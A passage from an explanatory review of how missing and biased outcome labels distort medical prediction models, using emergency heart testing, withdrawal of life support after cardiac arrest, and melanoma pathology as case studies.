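where μ is the rate among people without a blockage and ζ is the extra risk from having one. If 6% of a group have an event, μ is 1% and ζ is 50%, then 10% of the group had a blockage. If ζ is only 25%, the figure is 20%. If μ is 4% and ζ is 50%, it is 4%. Nobody knows the true values, so the event rate can't simply replace the missing test result.

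Some errors make the event rate too low. Many blockages cause no event within 30 days. The hospital's records also don't include heart attacks treated elsewhere, and there is a large unaffiliated hospital two blocks away. The data on deaths are more complete because they come from Social Security records.

Some events would have happened anyway, which is the more serious problem for the argument. The 2% limit allows for a normal background rate, but patients whom a model rates as high-risk are probably sicker in other ways and more likely to die of something else. The researchers excluded elderly and very ill patients, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

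### Patients who might not benefit from treatment

Doctors may also have recognised that a patient was at high risk but decided against testing because the patient was too frail for a stent or surgery. The untested patients whom the model flagged were 58.5 years old on average, close to the average of 57.8 for tested patients. Patients with a recorded reason to avoid treatment averaged 68.5. This is some evidence against the frailty explanation, though age is a crude measure of frailty.

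A better check is whether patients got the cheap tests. Doctors who suspect a heart attack will order an ECG and a troponin test even for someone who can't have surgery, because the results guide medication and monitoring. If a patient didn't get these tests, doctors probably didn't suspect a heart attack. In the highest-risk quarter, 19.1% of patients had neither an ECG nor a test for blockage, and 41.2% had neither a troponin test nor a test for blockage.

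Among untested patients in this quarter, the event rate was 7.5% overall, 4.3% for those without an ECG and 6.6% for those without a troponin test. The drop from 7.5% to 4.3% suggests that doctors knowingly left some high-risk patients untested. Both lower rates are still above 2%, but the ECG estimate is imprecise. The appendix gives a similar estimate of 4.2% with a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, so the true rate could be close to 2%.

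### Shifts that test more

Mullainathan and Obermeyer's other substitute for the missing labels resembles the comparison of lenient and strict judges. A patient who arrives at an emergency department first sees a triage team, mostly nurses, who assess how urgent the case is. One nurse may notice that a patient with chest pain is sweating and tell the doctor, while another may attribute the sweat to the weather. Patients are therefore tested more on some shifts than on others, and they don't choose their shift on that basis.

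The researchers compared shifts after accounting for the year, week, weekday, hour and predicted risk. Patients on high- and low-testing shifts were similar in age, sex, income and risk factors for heart disease. Overall, patients on high-testing shifts were no less likely to die or have heart problems over the following year. But among the fifth of patients at highest risk, one-year mortality was 2.6 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest, a reduction of 34%.

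This is the study's most direct evidence that doctors should have tested more of these patients. It compares what happened to similar people under different testing rates, so it doesn't depend on the 2% limit or on assumptions about who could benefit from treatment.

The size of the effect is harder to accept. When the researchers sorted shifts into four groups by their estimated tendency to test, testing rates for the highest-risk patients ranged from 5.8% in the lowest group to 32.3% in the highest. If the 2.6-point difference in mortality applies to that range, about one death was prevented for every ten extra tests. But when they measured each shift by how often it tested its other patients, the difference in testing was much smaller. A high-risk patient arriving on a Monday evening had a 16.8% chance of a test on the lowest-testing shifts and 19.9% on the highest. That 3.1-point increase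 in testing could hardly reduce deaths by 2.6 points.

Triage teams that prompt more testing may also improve care in other ways, such as spotting serious illness sooner. The researchers reply that generally better care should have helped lower-risk patients too, and they found no sign that it did. But an attentive team might help the sickest patients most. The result is therefore better evidence that under-testing exists than of how many lives more testing would save.

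### How many patients doctors should have tested

The August 2021 draft of the study estimated that the missing tests amounted to 61% of the tests doctors already did. The later version gives a range from 15.6% to 99.5%. The lower figure covers only the highest-risk fifth of patients, where the fall in mortality was statistically significant, and is based on raising their average testing rate from 18.1% to 32.3%, the rate on the highest-testing shifts. The upper figure covers every group for whom testing looked cost-effective. It assumes that untested patients would benefit as much as tested patients with the same predicted risk, but the ECG data had undermined that assumption.

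On the lower figure, the number of tests would fall by 47%, and 29% of the remaining tests would be on patients doctors don't currently test. A hospital couldn't achieve this by telling doctors to order fewer tests. Doctors on low-testing shifts tested fewer low-risk patients (0.4%, compared with 3.0% on high-testing shifts), but their testing of high-risk patients was lower by a similar proportion.

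This evidence doesn't support testing everyone with a high score. Baicker and Obermeyer (2022), in *Overuse and Underuse of Health Care*, point out that the data include no shifts that tested more than 32.3% of these patients, so the data can't show what would happen at higher rates. Some high-risk patients may go untested for good reasons, such as a bruise that explains the chest pain.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer also looked for the causes of doctors' mistakes. A model with 49 variables best predicted whom doctors tested, while one with 224 best predicted the test results, which suggests that doctors think about risk too simply. Doctors also seemed to give too much weight to chest pain, since patients who reported it were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than other patients with the same predicted risk. The evidence about chest pain is weaker because it relies on predicted risk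 for untested patients. If doctors test people without chest pain only when something else looks wrong, the model will overestimate the risk for untested patients without chest pain, and doctors will appear to overreact to chest pain.

### Other hospitals and later trials

The researchers repeated part of the analysis on 4.4 million emergency visits from Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. By the same $150,000 standard, 52.6% of tests were not worth doing, so over-testing is not limited to one hospital. They also estimated that doctors should have added tests equal to at least 17.9% of the current number. But the insurance claims contained no ECG or troponin results and no arrival times, so the researchers couldn't compare shifts or check whether doctors had suspected a problem. The 2% limit is also less useful here because untested Medicare patients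 as a whole had an event rate of 5.3%, partly because they were older and sicker and partly because no blood tests were available to confirm the diagnoses.

*Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* (2025) instead works backward from later events. It starts with Medicare patients admitted to hospital for one of ten dangerous conditions and checks whether they had visited an emergency department in the previous nine days. After allowing for how often such patients would have visited an emergency department anyway, it estimates that 3.2% of admissions followed a possible missed diagnosis. This figure can't be compared directly with the rates above, because it is a share of admissions and leaves out anyone who died without reaching hospital.

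A randomised trial could settle whether alerting doctors to high-risk patients saves lives. *Using AI to support heart attack diagnosis in emergency department* (Medical Xpress, 2024) reports on a trial of a different AI tool, which was safe and led to more evidence-based care but did not improve patients' outcomes. Healio (2024) reports that the combined risk of cardiovascular death, heart attack and unplanned readmission was 20% lower with the tool, with a margin of error from 38% lower to 3% higher. The trial covered patients whom doctors already suspected of having heart problems, so it did not test whether doctors overlook others.

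Baicker and Obermeyer wrote in 2022 that a randomised trial of the algorithm from the original study was under way. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) describes a planned trial called HeartSpot, which will build an existing prediction model into emergency care and measure both doctors' decisions and patients' health. No results appear to have been published by late 2026. NIH's grant record *Project 1* (2024) describes a HeartSpot evaluation for patients with Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. The original study excluded patients with dementia, so its results provide little evidence of how well the tool will work for them.

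## Coma after cardiac arrest: deaths that follow the end of treatment

Most patients in the emergency department study had no test result on file, while the records of comatose patients look more complete than they are. In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping and the brain goes without oxygen until someone restarts the heart. Many patients then lie in a coma on life support while doctors try to predict whether they will wake. If the outlook seems hopeless, the family usually agrees to end life support, and the patient dies. Ending life support is the most common cause of death after cardiac arrest in the United States, where it happens to 40 to 80% of comatose survivors, according to *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest*.

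The true outcome, Y*, is whether the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if treatment had continued. Nobody can observe this once life support has ended, but the outcome column still contains an accurate record of a death.

### How a rule produces its own evidence

Suppose a hospital has 200 comatose patients, and 100 of them don't react to pain on the third day. With continued treatment, 20 of those 100 would recover, as would 60 of the other 100. The doctors believe that patients who don't react have almost no chance of recovery, so they end life support for 90 of them, including 18 who would have recovered. Two of the remaining ten recover. The recorded recovery rate for these 100 patients is therefore 2%, and a model trained on the records will predict 2% for similar patients, although their true chance with continued treatment is 20%. If the doctors take the 2% rate as confirmation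 and end life support for every patient who doesn't react, the next year's rate will be zero.

This is a self-fulfilling prophecy, and it makes the sign look more accurate on the usual measures. If all 200 patients stayed on treatment, the sign would predict their outcomes with an AUC of 0.71. If doctors ended life support for everyone with the sign, the AUC would rise to 0.86, because the 20 patients who had the sign but would have recovered would die instead.

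Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove a general version for a model with one yes-or-no feature. If a hospital that used to treat everyone starts treating only patients with a good predicted outcome, and the treatment never does harm, the model's AUC can't fall after the change, however many patients die as a result. Conversely, a model that leads doctors to save high-risk patients may become less accurate, because the patients it flagged survive. Monitoring accuracy after deployment is therefore not enough to tell whether a model is helping.

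### Keeping or deleting the deaths

In the bail data, a developer can at least see which defendants have no outcome. Here the decision changes the outcome, as tutoring did for the students in the first section, so a label exists and may be misleading. If the developer keeps these deaths as failures to recover, the 18 patients in the example have the wrong label, which is a measurement gap. Deleting them produces a selection gap instead, since doctors usually continue treatment for the patients who look most likely to wake. (In the example, deletion would happen to give the right answer, two in ten, but only because the doctors chose the 90 without regard to their real prospects.)

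A third option is to record the end of treatment as a separate kind of event. *Neurological Prognostication of Post-Cardiac-Arrest Coma Patients Using EEG Data* (2023) does this with a model in which waking, withdrawal of life support and death from other causes are competing outcomes, each of which prevents the others. This separates withdrawal from other deaths, but whether those patients would have woken with continued treatment remains unknown.

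Without further assumptions, the data are consistent with a very wide range of recovery rates. Among 2,391 comatose patients at one US centre, 26% recovered, but the figure would have been 86% if everyone with an uncertain outcome had recovered too.

### Asking experts what would have happened

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) report those figures in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*. They asked 38 international experts to review the 1,431 uncertain cases. Doctors had ended life support for 867 of these patients because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The researchers included the others, who died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, because doctors might have held back some treatments, such as dialysis.

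Groups of three or four experts met by video and went through each patient's history, brain scans and EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity). Each expert then separately estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive with continued treatment, choosing one of seven ranges from "no chance" to "more likely than not".

In 64% of cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more, a level that doctors in an earlier survey had considered clinically important. But the median estimate was below 1%, and at least one expert went as high as 10% in only 14% of cases, so the 64% doesn't mean that most of the deaths were avoidable. It also depends on the number of reviewers, because each extra expert adds another chance of an estimate of 1% or more.

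The timing of the decisions is also a concern. Half of the withdrawals for poor neurological outlook happened within 76 hours of the arrest, but a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake.

### Ten labels for the same patients

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, used the panel's estimates to compare ten ways of handling patients who died after withdrawal. Of the 2,676 patients in their data, 1,650 were in this group. For five of the methods, the table shows how many of these patients the resulting model gave a 1% chance of recovery or less, a common threshold for ending treatment.

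| Method | Main assumption | Patients at or below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Label them all "no recovery" | Every withdrawal was correct | 52.0% |
| Leave them out | Labels are missing at random | 30.1% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar patient who stayed on treatment | The recorded features capture the similarities that matter | 23.4% |
| Use every expert's estimate | All the experts are equally credible | 6.7% |
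| Use the highest estimate | The most optimistic expert is right | 0.6% |

All ten models had an AUC between 0.92 and 0.93 on patients with known outcomes, so the usual test did not distinguish between them. Yet for about a fifth of the patients who died after withdrawal, one model predicted a chance of 1% or less and another predicted more than 10%. The models also ranked patients differently, so they disagreed about more than the overall level of risk.

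### Training on the experts' estimates

In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (August 2026), Shen, Huang and colleagues proposed testing models separately on certain and uncertain cases. Of the 1,068 patients whose cases were certain, 726 recovered and 342 either left hospital unresponsive or were declared brain-dead. For the 1,429 uncertain cases, they converted each estimate from the expert panel to a number, usually the top of its range, and averaged the numbers for each patient.

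Their neural network learns from both groups by minimising

error on certain cases + λ × average of (prediction − experts' average)² on uncertain cases

The setting λ controls how much weight the experts' judgments get. A second setting gives extra weight to patients whose poor outcome is certain, since they probably resemble the uncertain cases most.

For certain cases, the researchers reported the AUC and the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. For uncertain cases, they measured the average distance between the prediction and the experts' average. They tested each model only on patients it had not trained on. Lower values are better in the last two columns.

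| Model | AUC, certain cases | Brier score, certain cases | Distance from experts, uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, certain cases only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Neural network, moderate settings | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Neural network, strong settings | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |
| Boosted trees, certain cases only | 0.871 | 0.120 | 0.405 |
| Boosted trees, experts' average as label | 0.878 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
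| Boosted trees, uncertain cases labelled "no recovery" | 0.873 | 0.193 | 0.140 |

A network trained only on the certain cases differed from the experts by 41 percentage points on average. Because 68% of the patients in its training group recovered, it predicted a much higher chance of recovery for the uncertain patients than the experts did. Stronger settings closed most of that gap but made the probabilities for the certain cases much less accurate. Even the moderate network had a slightly worse Brier score than the roughly 0.218 that would result from predicting 68% for every certain case. The AUC barely changed because it measures only how well a model ranks patients.

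The last two rows show a problem with using the experts' estimates as a standard. Training with every uncertain patient labelled "no recovery" gave predictions slightly closer to the experts' estimates than training on the experts' average did, although the estimates were meant to improve on that practice. The same was true of the two other types of model on which the researchers tried both labels. Most of the estimates are close to zero, so a model can match them closely by predicting a low chance of recovery for everyone. The strongest settings did this, lowering predictions even for patients whom every expert had given more than a 1% chance.

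### Where treatment continues

In South Korea and parts of Italy, doctors rarely or never end life support, so their records come much closer to Y*. *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,220 patients from these countries with 497 patients from two international trials whose doctors had ended life support more than 72 hours after the arrest. Patients were matched by their estimated risk of having life support ended and their number of warning signs under European guidelines.

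None of the matched Korean or Italian patients with two or more signs could live independently six months later. Death after withdrawal is therefore probably a fair label for patients with that many signs if the model predicts independent recovery. It would be less reliable for a model that predicts any return of consciousness, because 15% of the Korean patients and 25% of the Italian patients survived with severe disability.

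Patients with fewer than two signs did much better when treatment continued. Across all matched pairs, 18% of the Korean patients and 26% of the Italian ones had a good outcome, compared with at most 0.3% of the patients whose treatment ended. Lagebrant and colleagues present these as rates for patients with an unclear outlook, but the totals include patients with two or more signs, none of whom did well. Without them, the rates are about 37% and 46%. Some of the difference may be due to things the trial doctors saw but the researchers couldn't match on. Still, it suggests that the labels are least reliable for patients with an unclear outlook, and doctors do end treatment for such patients. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* describes a German group in which doctors limited treatment early for about a third of the patients with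 an unclear outlook.

Lagebrant and colleagues weighted the Korean and Italian results to estimate that 17 to 18% of all 497 patients would have had a good outcome with continued treatment. The expert panel was much less hopeful, but only 21% of its cases had a heart rhythm that responds to an electric shock, compared with about 62% of the trial patients. Such a rhythm is associated with better recovery.

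A newer German study, *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026), followed 101 patients who were still comatose after three days and whose doctors did not end life support in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 of them (about 33%) had a good outcome. That percentage overstates the recovery rate for comatose patients in general, because the study excluded 39 others whose treatment ended early and whose test results were mostly worse. If none of those 39 would have recovered, the rate would be about 24%.

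The warning signs were more reliable in the second week than in the first. In the first week, pupil and corneal reflexes were absent in 5 of the 29 tested patients who later did well, compared with only 1 of 33 in the second week. None of the 16 patients with two or more signs in the second week had a good outcome. That agrees with the Korean and Italian results, but the group was small and the doctors knew the test results while treating them. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* adds that one hospital followed patients who stayed on life support despite poor results and found no unexpected late recoveries.

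### Experts who learned from the same deaths

Doctors normally get better at prediction by finding out when they were wrong, but they never find out after ending life support. In the example, a doctor who had followed all 100 patients with the sign would have seen two recover. Asked how likely one of the 90 who died would have been to recover with continued life support, that doctor would naturally say about 2%, when the true figure is 20%. Averaging the answers of several such doctors wouldn't help, because they would share the same error. A model trained on their estimates would learn the error, and a test against those estimates would score it as correct.

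Elmer and colleagues acknowledge that the experts had trained without this feedback. The experts also knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. When they reviewed 34 cases again at least a year later, they mostly gave the same answers, but a shared bias would produce the same consistency.

In one check against real outcomes, the researchers included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts. No expert gave any of them a 25% or lower chance of recovery. But the experts saw information up to the day of discharge, which may have included signs of improvement. The check also covered only patients who had recovered. It shows that experts can recognise a recovery, but not that patients they give a 1% chance recover 1% of the time.

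Korean and Italian records could provide a better test, which none of these studies ran. Researchers could show the panel only what doctors knew on the third day, then compare its estimates with what happened. If 10% of the patients to whom the panel gave a 1% chance of recovery actually recovered, its estimates for the American patients would probably be too low as well.

Until someone does, the estimates are more useful for identifying doubtful labels than for replacing them. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest building models that predict something observable instead, such as how experts have judged similar patients. Developers could test such a model properly, but families would have to understand that it predicts an opinion, which may be too pessimistic.

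## Melanoma: a diagnosis that rests on expert opinion

Researchers asked experts to guess an outcome nobody could see for the coma patients, but in skin cancer, expert opinion is the usual source of the label. Melanoma is a cancer of the skin's pigment cells that can spread and kill. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious mole takes a biopsy, usually by cutting out the whole mole. A pathologist then examines thin stained slices under a microscope and decides whether the mole is melanoma. There are also molecular tests, but Elder (2024) points out in *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* that researchers have mostly checked them against experts' diagnoses, not deaths.

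Anyone who trains a model on skin images faces three problems. Most moles never reach a pathologist, so they have no tissue diagnosis. When a pathologist does examine a mole, the label is that person's opinion, and another pathologist might disagree. Even if pathologists all agree, their diagnosis can't show whether the lesion would have killed the patient, because the biopsy removed it.

How much each problem matters depends on what Y* stands for. If Y* means "fits pathologists' definition of melanoma", unbiopsied moles can cause a selection gap and pathologists' errors can cause a measurement gap. If Y* means "would have harmed the patient if left alone", no removed lesion has a label.

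### Eight pathologists and 792 lesions

In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues collected 792 suspicious lesions from eight German university hospitals. Eight outside pathologists, with a median of 34 years' experience, independently examined a digital slide of each lesion. They also saw the patient's age, sex, skin type and history of melanoma. Each pathologist classified the lesion as invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma (also called melanoma in situ, which has not grown below the skin's outer layer), ordinary mole or "other".

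All eight agreed on 424 lesions (53.5%), and five to seven agreed on another 296. The remaining 72 had no majority. The table groups the lesions by their final label.

| Final label | Lesions | All eight agreed | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive melanoma, thicker than 1 mm | 96 | 77% | 3% |
| Invasive melanoma, up to 1 mm | 103 | 22% | 33% |
| Non-invasive melanoma | 73 | 14% | 8% |
| Ordinary mole | 373 | 64% | 5% |
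| Other | 147 | 54% | 7% |

The pathologists mostly agreed about thick melanomas but agreed much less about thin and non-invasive ones, which are most of what skin cancer screening finds. They were unanimous in only 10 of 73 cases of non-invasive melanoma.

A dataset needs a label for every lesion, so the researchers let the most experienced panel member decide the 72 cases without a majority. That pathologist labelled 37 of them (51%) invasive melanoma, whereas the majority had chosen that label for 22.5% of the other lesions. Melanoma may be more common among hard cases, but this pathologist also diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than anyone else on the panel, in 28.9% of all lesions, compared with 18.8% for the pathologist who did so least. A different arbiter could have produced noticeably different "ground truth". The choice also affects the table, where one person's decision placed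 34 of the 103 lesions in the thin invasive melanoma row.

Other studies break ties differently. Katz, O'Brien and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of a Diagnostic Classification System*, had between five and nine pathologists classify each of 217 lesions from an Australian clinic. They used the most common diagnosis as the reference and, in a tie, chose the more severe one. In a training set, this rule makes doubtful lesions more likely to be labelled as cancer, though it may be a sensible precaution when treating a patient.

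Ordinary care often involves no panel. The German panel's label differed from the local hospital's diagnosis in 118 cases (14.9%). In 53 of these, the local pathologist had diagnosed invasive melanoma, and the panel changed 27 to non-invasive melanoma, 15 to ordinary moles and 11 to something else. In 11 of the 118 cases, all eight panel members agreed on a diagnosis that differed from the local pathologist's.

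These disagreements don't prove the local pathologists were wrong, because the panel saw only one standard slide per lesion and had no additional stains. One hospital routinely used such stains for doubtful lesions and required a second pathologist to confirm every melanoma. Its diagnoses differed from the panel's in 5.7% of cases, compared with 17.5 to 19.3% at the other hospitals with enough lesions to compare. That suggests second opinions and additional stains improve consistency, although the hospital may have had easier cases.

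### A definition that changes over time

Some disagreements between pathologists follow a pattern, so a model can't average them out as it could random ones. At Massachusetts General Hospital, pathologists re-examined lesions from 20 years earlier without seeing the original diagnosis. According to Elder, they diagnosed melanoma in about a third of the lesions that their predecessors had called unusual-looking moles. An archive covering several decades may therefore contain both labels for lesions that look the same.

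The diagnosis also depends on the pathologist's training. *Overdiagnosis of Melanoma In Situ* (Greco, Di Guardo and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that specialists in skin pathology give more severe diagnoses than general pathologists do for the same slides. Specialists who see more of these lesions also give more severe diagnoses than those who see fewer. A developer who hires the most specialised experts available should therefore expect more melanoma labels in the dataset. Fear of lawsuits is another influence. In a US survey cited by Katz and colleagues, one in four pathologists said it led them to choose a more severe diagnosis.

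Greco and colleagues also report that, in the largest study of this kind, pathologists matched a reference diagnosis 92% of the time for harmless moles and 72% for thicker invasive melanomas. The errors were concentrated in borderline lesions, with matches only 43% of the time for the thinnest invasive melanomas and 40% for a category that combined melanoma in situ with severely abnormal moles.

### How much melanoma is overdiagnosed

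Overdiagnosis means diagnosing a disease that would never have caused symptoms or death. It differs from an ordinary mistake because the pathologist may have correctly applied the definition of melanoma to a lesion that would have stayed harmless. Elder attributes overdiagnosis to overdetection, which comes from searching healthy people more thoroughly, and overdefinition, which comes from widening the definition.

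Cirillo (2025) notes in *Global epidemiological trends in the incidence and mortality for melanoma* that overdiagnosis is visible only in whole populations. The usual sign is that diagnoses rise while deaths hardly change. Greco and colleagues cite Danish records from 1999 to 2019, in which diagnoses of melanoma in situ rose by 476% in men and 357% in women. Deaths from melanoma stayed about the same, and the number of biopsies rose substantially.

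Successful early treatment could produce the same pattern if dangerous melanomas really did become more common and doctors removed the additional ones in time. Elder finds this implausible, because doctors would have had to catch nearly every additional dangerous melanoma to keep deaths from rising. Better drugs can't explain the whole pattern, since they began to reduce deaths only around 2013. Greco and colleagues add that a large US screening programme found more thin melanomas but did not reduce the number of thick ones. They also note that people with melanoma in situ are about as old as those with invasive melanoma, or older, although an early stage of the same disease should usually appear at a younger age.

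Researchers have tried to estimate the scale of overdiagnosis from changes in the lifetime risk of being diagnosed. For melanoma in situ, the risk among White American men had risen from 0.17% to 2.7% by 2018, according to Dermatology Times' *Melanoma overdiagnosis rising among white patients*. If the entire rise were overdiagnosis, it would account for 94% of the 2018 risk. In *Ecological study estimating melanoma overdiagnosis in the USA*, Adamson, Naik and colleagues (2024) estimated a slightly lower share, 89.4% for White men and 85.4% for White women. For all melanomas, including invasive ones, they estimated that 49.7% of diagnoses in White men and 64.6% in White women were overdiagnosis, together about 83,000 people in one year.

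Other methods give different answers. *Trends in histological subtypes of cutaneous melanoma in the Netherlands* (2026) cites a review of 28 studies whose estimates ranged from 29% to 60%. The share is hard to estimate partly because few populations remain unscreened, which leaves little to compare with. Screening also brings diagnoses forward. A melanoma found in 2018 that would have caused symptoms in 2025 looks like an extra case in 2018, and nobody knows how many years to allow for this. An earlier estimate by Adamson and colleagues, of about 60%, used Black Americans as the comparison group, which Adamson described as a limitation. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but estimates for melanoma in situ are consistently high, with Australian researchers putting the share between two thirds and three quarters.

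A dermatologist writing in Dermatology Times (2024) replied that doctors can't tell before removing a melanoma whether it would spread, and that most dermatologists would much rather remove one that would have stayed harmless than miss one that would have spread. This is a reasonable argument about how to treat a patient, and it doesn't conflict with the estimates. The same uncertainty prevents developers from using the estimates to correct the labels, because even if half the melanomas in a dataset were harmless, nobody could tell which ones.

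### Could models spread overdiagnosis?

Adamson and Welch (2019), in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem*, argued that models trained on these labels could make overdiagnosis worse. They distinguish two meanings of "cancer". Patients and their doctors care about a process, a tumour that will cause symptoms and death if untreated. Pathologists define cancer by how cells look at one moment, so a model trained on their labels learns to recognise that appearance. As Healthcare IT News quotes Adamson and Welch, the model's diagnoses would be "more consistent and more replicable" than human ones, but not necessarily closer to the truth.

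Consistency alone would keep overdiagnosis at its current level. Adamson and Welch expect it to rise because models are fast and cheap, so hospitals will examine more tissue from more people. They made a related point about screening in the Miami Herald's *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment* (2020). A model that detects subtler abnormalities will lead to more biopsies, and pathologists will judge more borderline lesions. If they call some of these cancer, the new diagnoses will appear to confirm that the model was right.

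A model could also reduce the number of biopsies and borderline slides. In the German study, dermatologists had suspected melanoma in 168 lesions that the panel judged not to be melanoma, and with a model's help they might have left some of those alone. The net effect depends on how many additional moles are checked with the model and how readily it flags them as suspicious. Adamson and Welch's claim that a model can't learn from pathologists' labels which tumours will kill is better supported than their forecast that overdiagnosis will increase.

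Developers still depend on such labels. In *Melan-Dx*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system that identifies types of mole and melanoma from microscope images. Two expert pathologists, one of them Elder, assigned the images to categories. In distinguishing melanoma from other lesions, the best version matched the experts' labels 86.9% of the time. Elder has argued that some lesions pathologists now call melanoma should not be called that, but a model trained on current categories will continue to label them as melanoma.

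### Moles that nobody biopsied

Most public collections of skin images contain moles that already worried a doctor enough to photograph them closely. These collections include few ordinary moles, so a model trained on them may perform badly on the rest of a patient's skin.

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a partnership of universities and companies, tried to solve this for its 2024 machine learning contest. *The SLICE-3D dataset* (Kurtansky, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) describes the training data. A booth with 92 cameras photographs the patient's whole body at once, and software crops a small picture of each mole or other mark. The dataset has 401,059 of these pictures from 1,042 patients.

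Only 1,068 of the pictured lesions were biopsied within three months of the photograph, and 157 of those were melanomas. The researchers call the labels on these biopsied lesions "strong". The other 399,991 lesions have "weak" labels, which means the researchers assumed they were benign. They reasoned that the dermatologist who had examined the patient's skin would have biopsied anything worrying.

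The assumption must be right for nearly all of these lesions, because the vast majority of moles are harmless. It is much safer than labelling every refused loan applicant as a defaulter. The approach gives the dataset the ordinary moles that older collections lack, but it also labels any melanoma that the dermatologist overlooked as "benign".

Doctors may have found some of the overlooked melanomas later, when they biopsied the same spot. But the researchers excluded any lesion biopsied more than three months before or after it was photographed. This kept doubtful labels out of the training data, and it also removed cases that could have helped show how often the dermatologists had missed a melanoma.

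The strong labels have the problems described earlier. At least 80 of the 157 melanomas were in situ, the type on which the German panel rarely agreed. The contest counts in situ and invasive melanomas equally as cancer, so a model gets as much credit for finding a lesion that might never have caused harm as for finding a dangerous one.

These choices have reached many developers. *Improving dataset transparency in dermatologic Artificial Intelligence using a dataset nutrition label* reports that the contest attracted more than 13,000 entrants and 79,000 submissions.

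### Why a model can look better than it is

Suppose a collection of 10,000 moles includes 100 melanomas. Dermatologists biopsy 80 of the melanomas and miss the other 20, which are recorded as benign. A model flags 76 of the 80 and 5 of the 20. According to the recorded labels, it caught 95% of the melanomas (76 of 80), but it actually caught 81% (81 of 100). The 5 it flagged that dermatologists had missed are counted as false alarms.

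This error is called verification bias. It arises when the cases that get a definitive test differ from those that don't in how easily the model can recognise them. The share of melanomas that a model really catches is

(share biopsied × share caught among those) + (share missed × share caught among those)

which here is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 25% = 81%. There would be no bias if the model caught the missed melanomas as often as the others. But a model that learns from doctors' biopsies will probably overlook the same melanomas they do. According to Elder, one fast-growing type often has little or no pigment and causes a disproportionate share of deaths. If dermatologists tended to miss these pale melanomas, the training data would teach the model that they are harmless.

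Verification bias can also make the worse model look better. Suppose a second model flags 70 of the 80 biopsied melanomas and 18 of the 20 that were missed. It catches 88 of 100, more than the first model, and would help a dermatologist much more because it finds melanomas that dermatologists overlook. But on the biopsied melanomas alone, it scores 87.5% and the first model scores 95%.

Reweighting doesn't reliably solve the problem. Suppose dermatologists biopsied 1,000 moles. The model flagged 400 of them, including 76 melanomas, and passed 600, including 4. It also flagged 600 of the 9,000 unbiopsied moles and passed the other 8,400. If the unbiopsied moles had the same melanoma rates as the biopsied ones, there would be 114 melanomas among the 600 and 56 among the 8,400. That implies 250 melanomas in total, of which the model caught 190, or 76%. This estimate is too low, because it assumes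 170 melanomas among the unbiopsied moles when there are only 20. The dermatologists could feel each mole and ask whether it had changed, so they left alone many that looked suspicious only in the picture. Doctors' unrecorded information caused the same kind of overestimate for untested heart patients.

Removing a random sample of the unbiopsied moles would avoid that assumption, but taking 1,000 of the 9,000 would find only about two melanomas and leave many scars.

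The ISIC contest used the same kind of labels to score the models. *Automated triage of cancer-suspicious skin lesions with 3D total-body photography* (Kurtansky, Gillis and colleagues, 2025) reports the results on 370,704 lesions from 935 other patients. Only 916 of those lesions had a biopsy, and 342 were skin cancers, including 99 melanomas. With its threshold set low enough to catch 80% of the known cancers, the winning model flagged about 51 lesions for each cancer it found. A dermatologist would then examine roughly 15 lesions per patient instead of several hundred.

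The result is useful, but the 80% covers only cancers that doctors had already found. If they had missed another 20 melanomas, only about 1 in 18,000 "benign" labels would be wrong as a result, but those 20 would be 17% of all the melanomas. Even a very low rate of wrong labels can therefore cause a large error in the measured share of cancers that a model detects. Kurtansky and colleagues call for clinical studies and warn that such tools could contribute to overdiagnosis.

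### Combining several opinions

The most common remedy for disagreement between pathologists is to ask several of them. Developers then average the answers or take a majority vote (Zabihollahy, Mankaruos and colleagues, 2025, *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists*).

A majority vote reduces the effect of one person's mistake, but it treats all pathologists as equally reliable and discards how close the vote was. A lesion that five of eight pathologists call melanoma gets the same label as one on which all eight agree.

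In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each rater is. It assumes that every case has a true class that nobody sees. Each rater has a set of error rates, such as how often he or she calls a harmless mole melanoma. If p is the share of cases in a class, the chance that a case belongs to that class is proportional to

p × (chance of rater 1's answer for that class) × (chance of rater 2's answer) × …

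Suppose 20% of lesions are melanomas. Pathologists A and B each say "melanoma" for 90% of melanomas, but also for 30% of harmless moles. Pathologist C says it for only 70% of melanomas and 2% of harmless moles. On one lesion, A and B say "melanoma" and C says "harmless". A majority vote would label the lesion melanoma, but the formula gives 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.049 for melanoma and 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.071 for harmless, so the chance of melanoma is only 41%.

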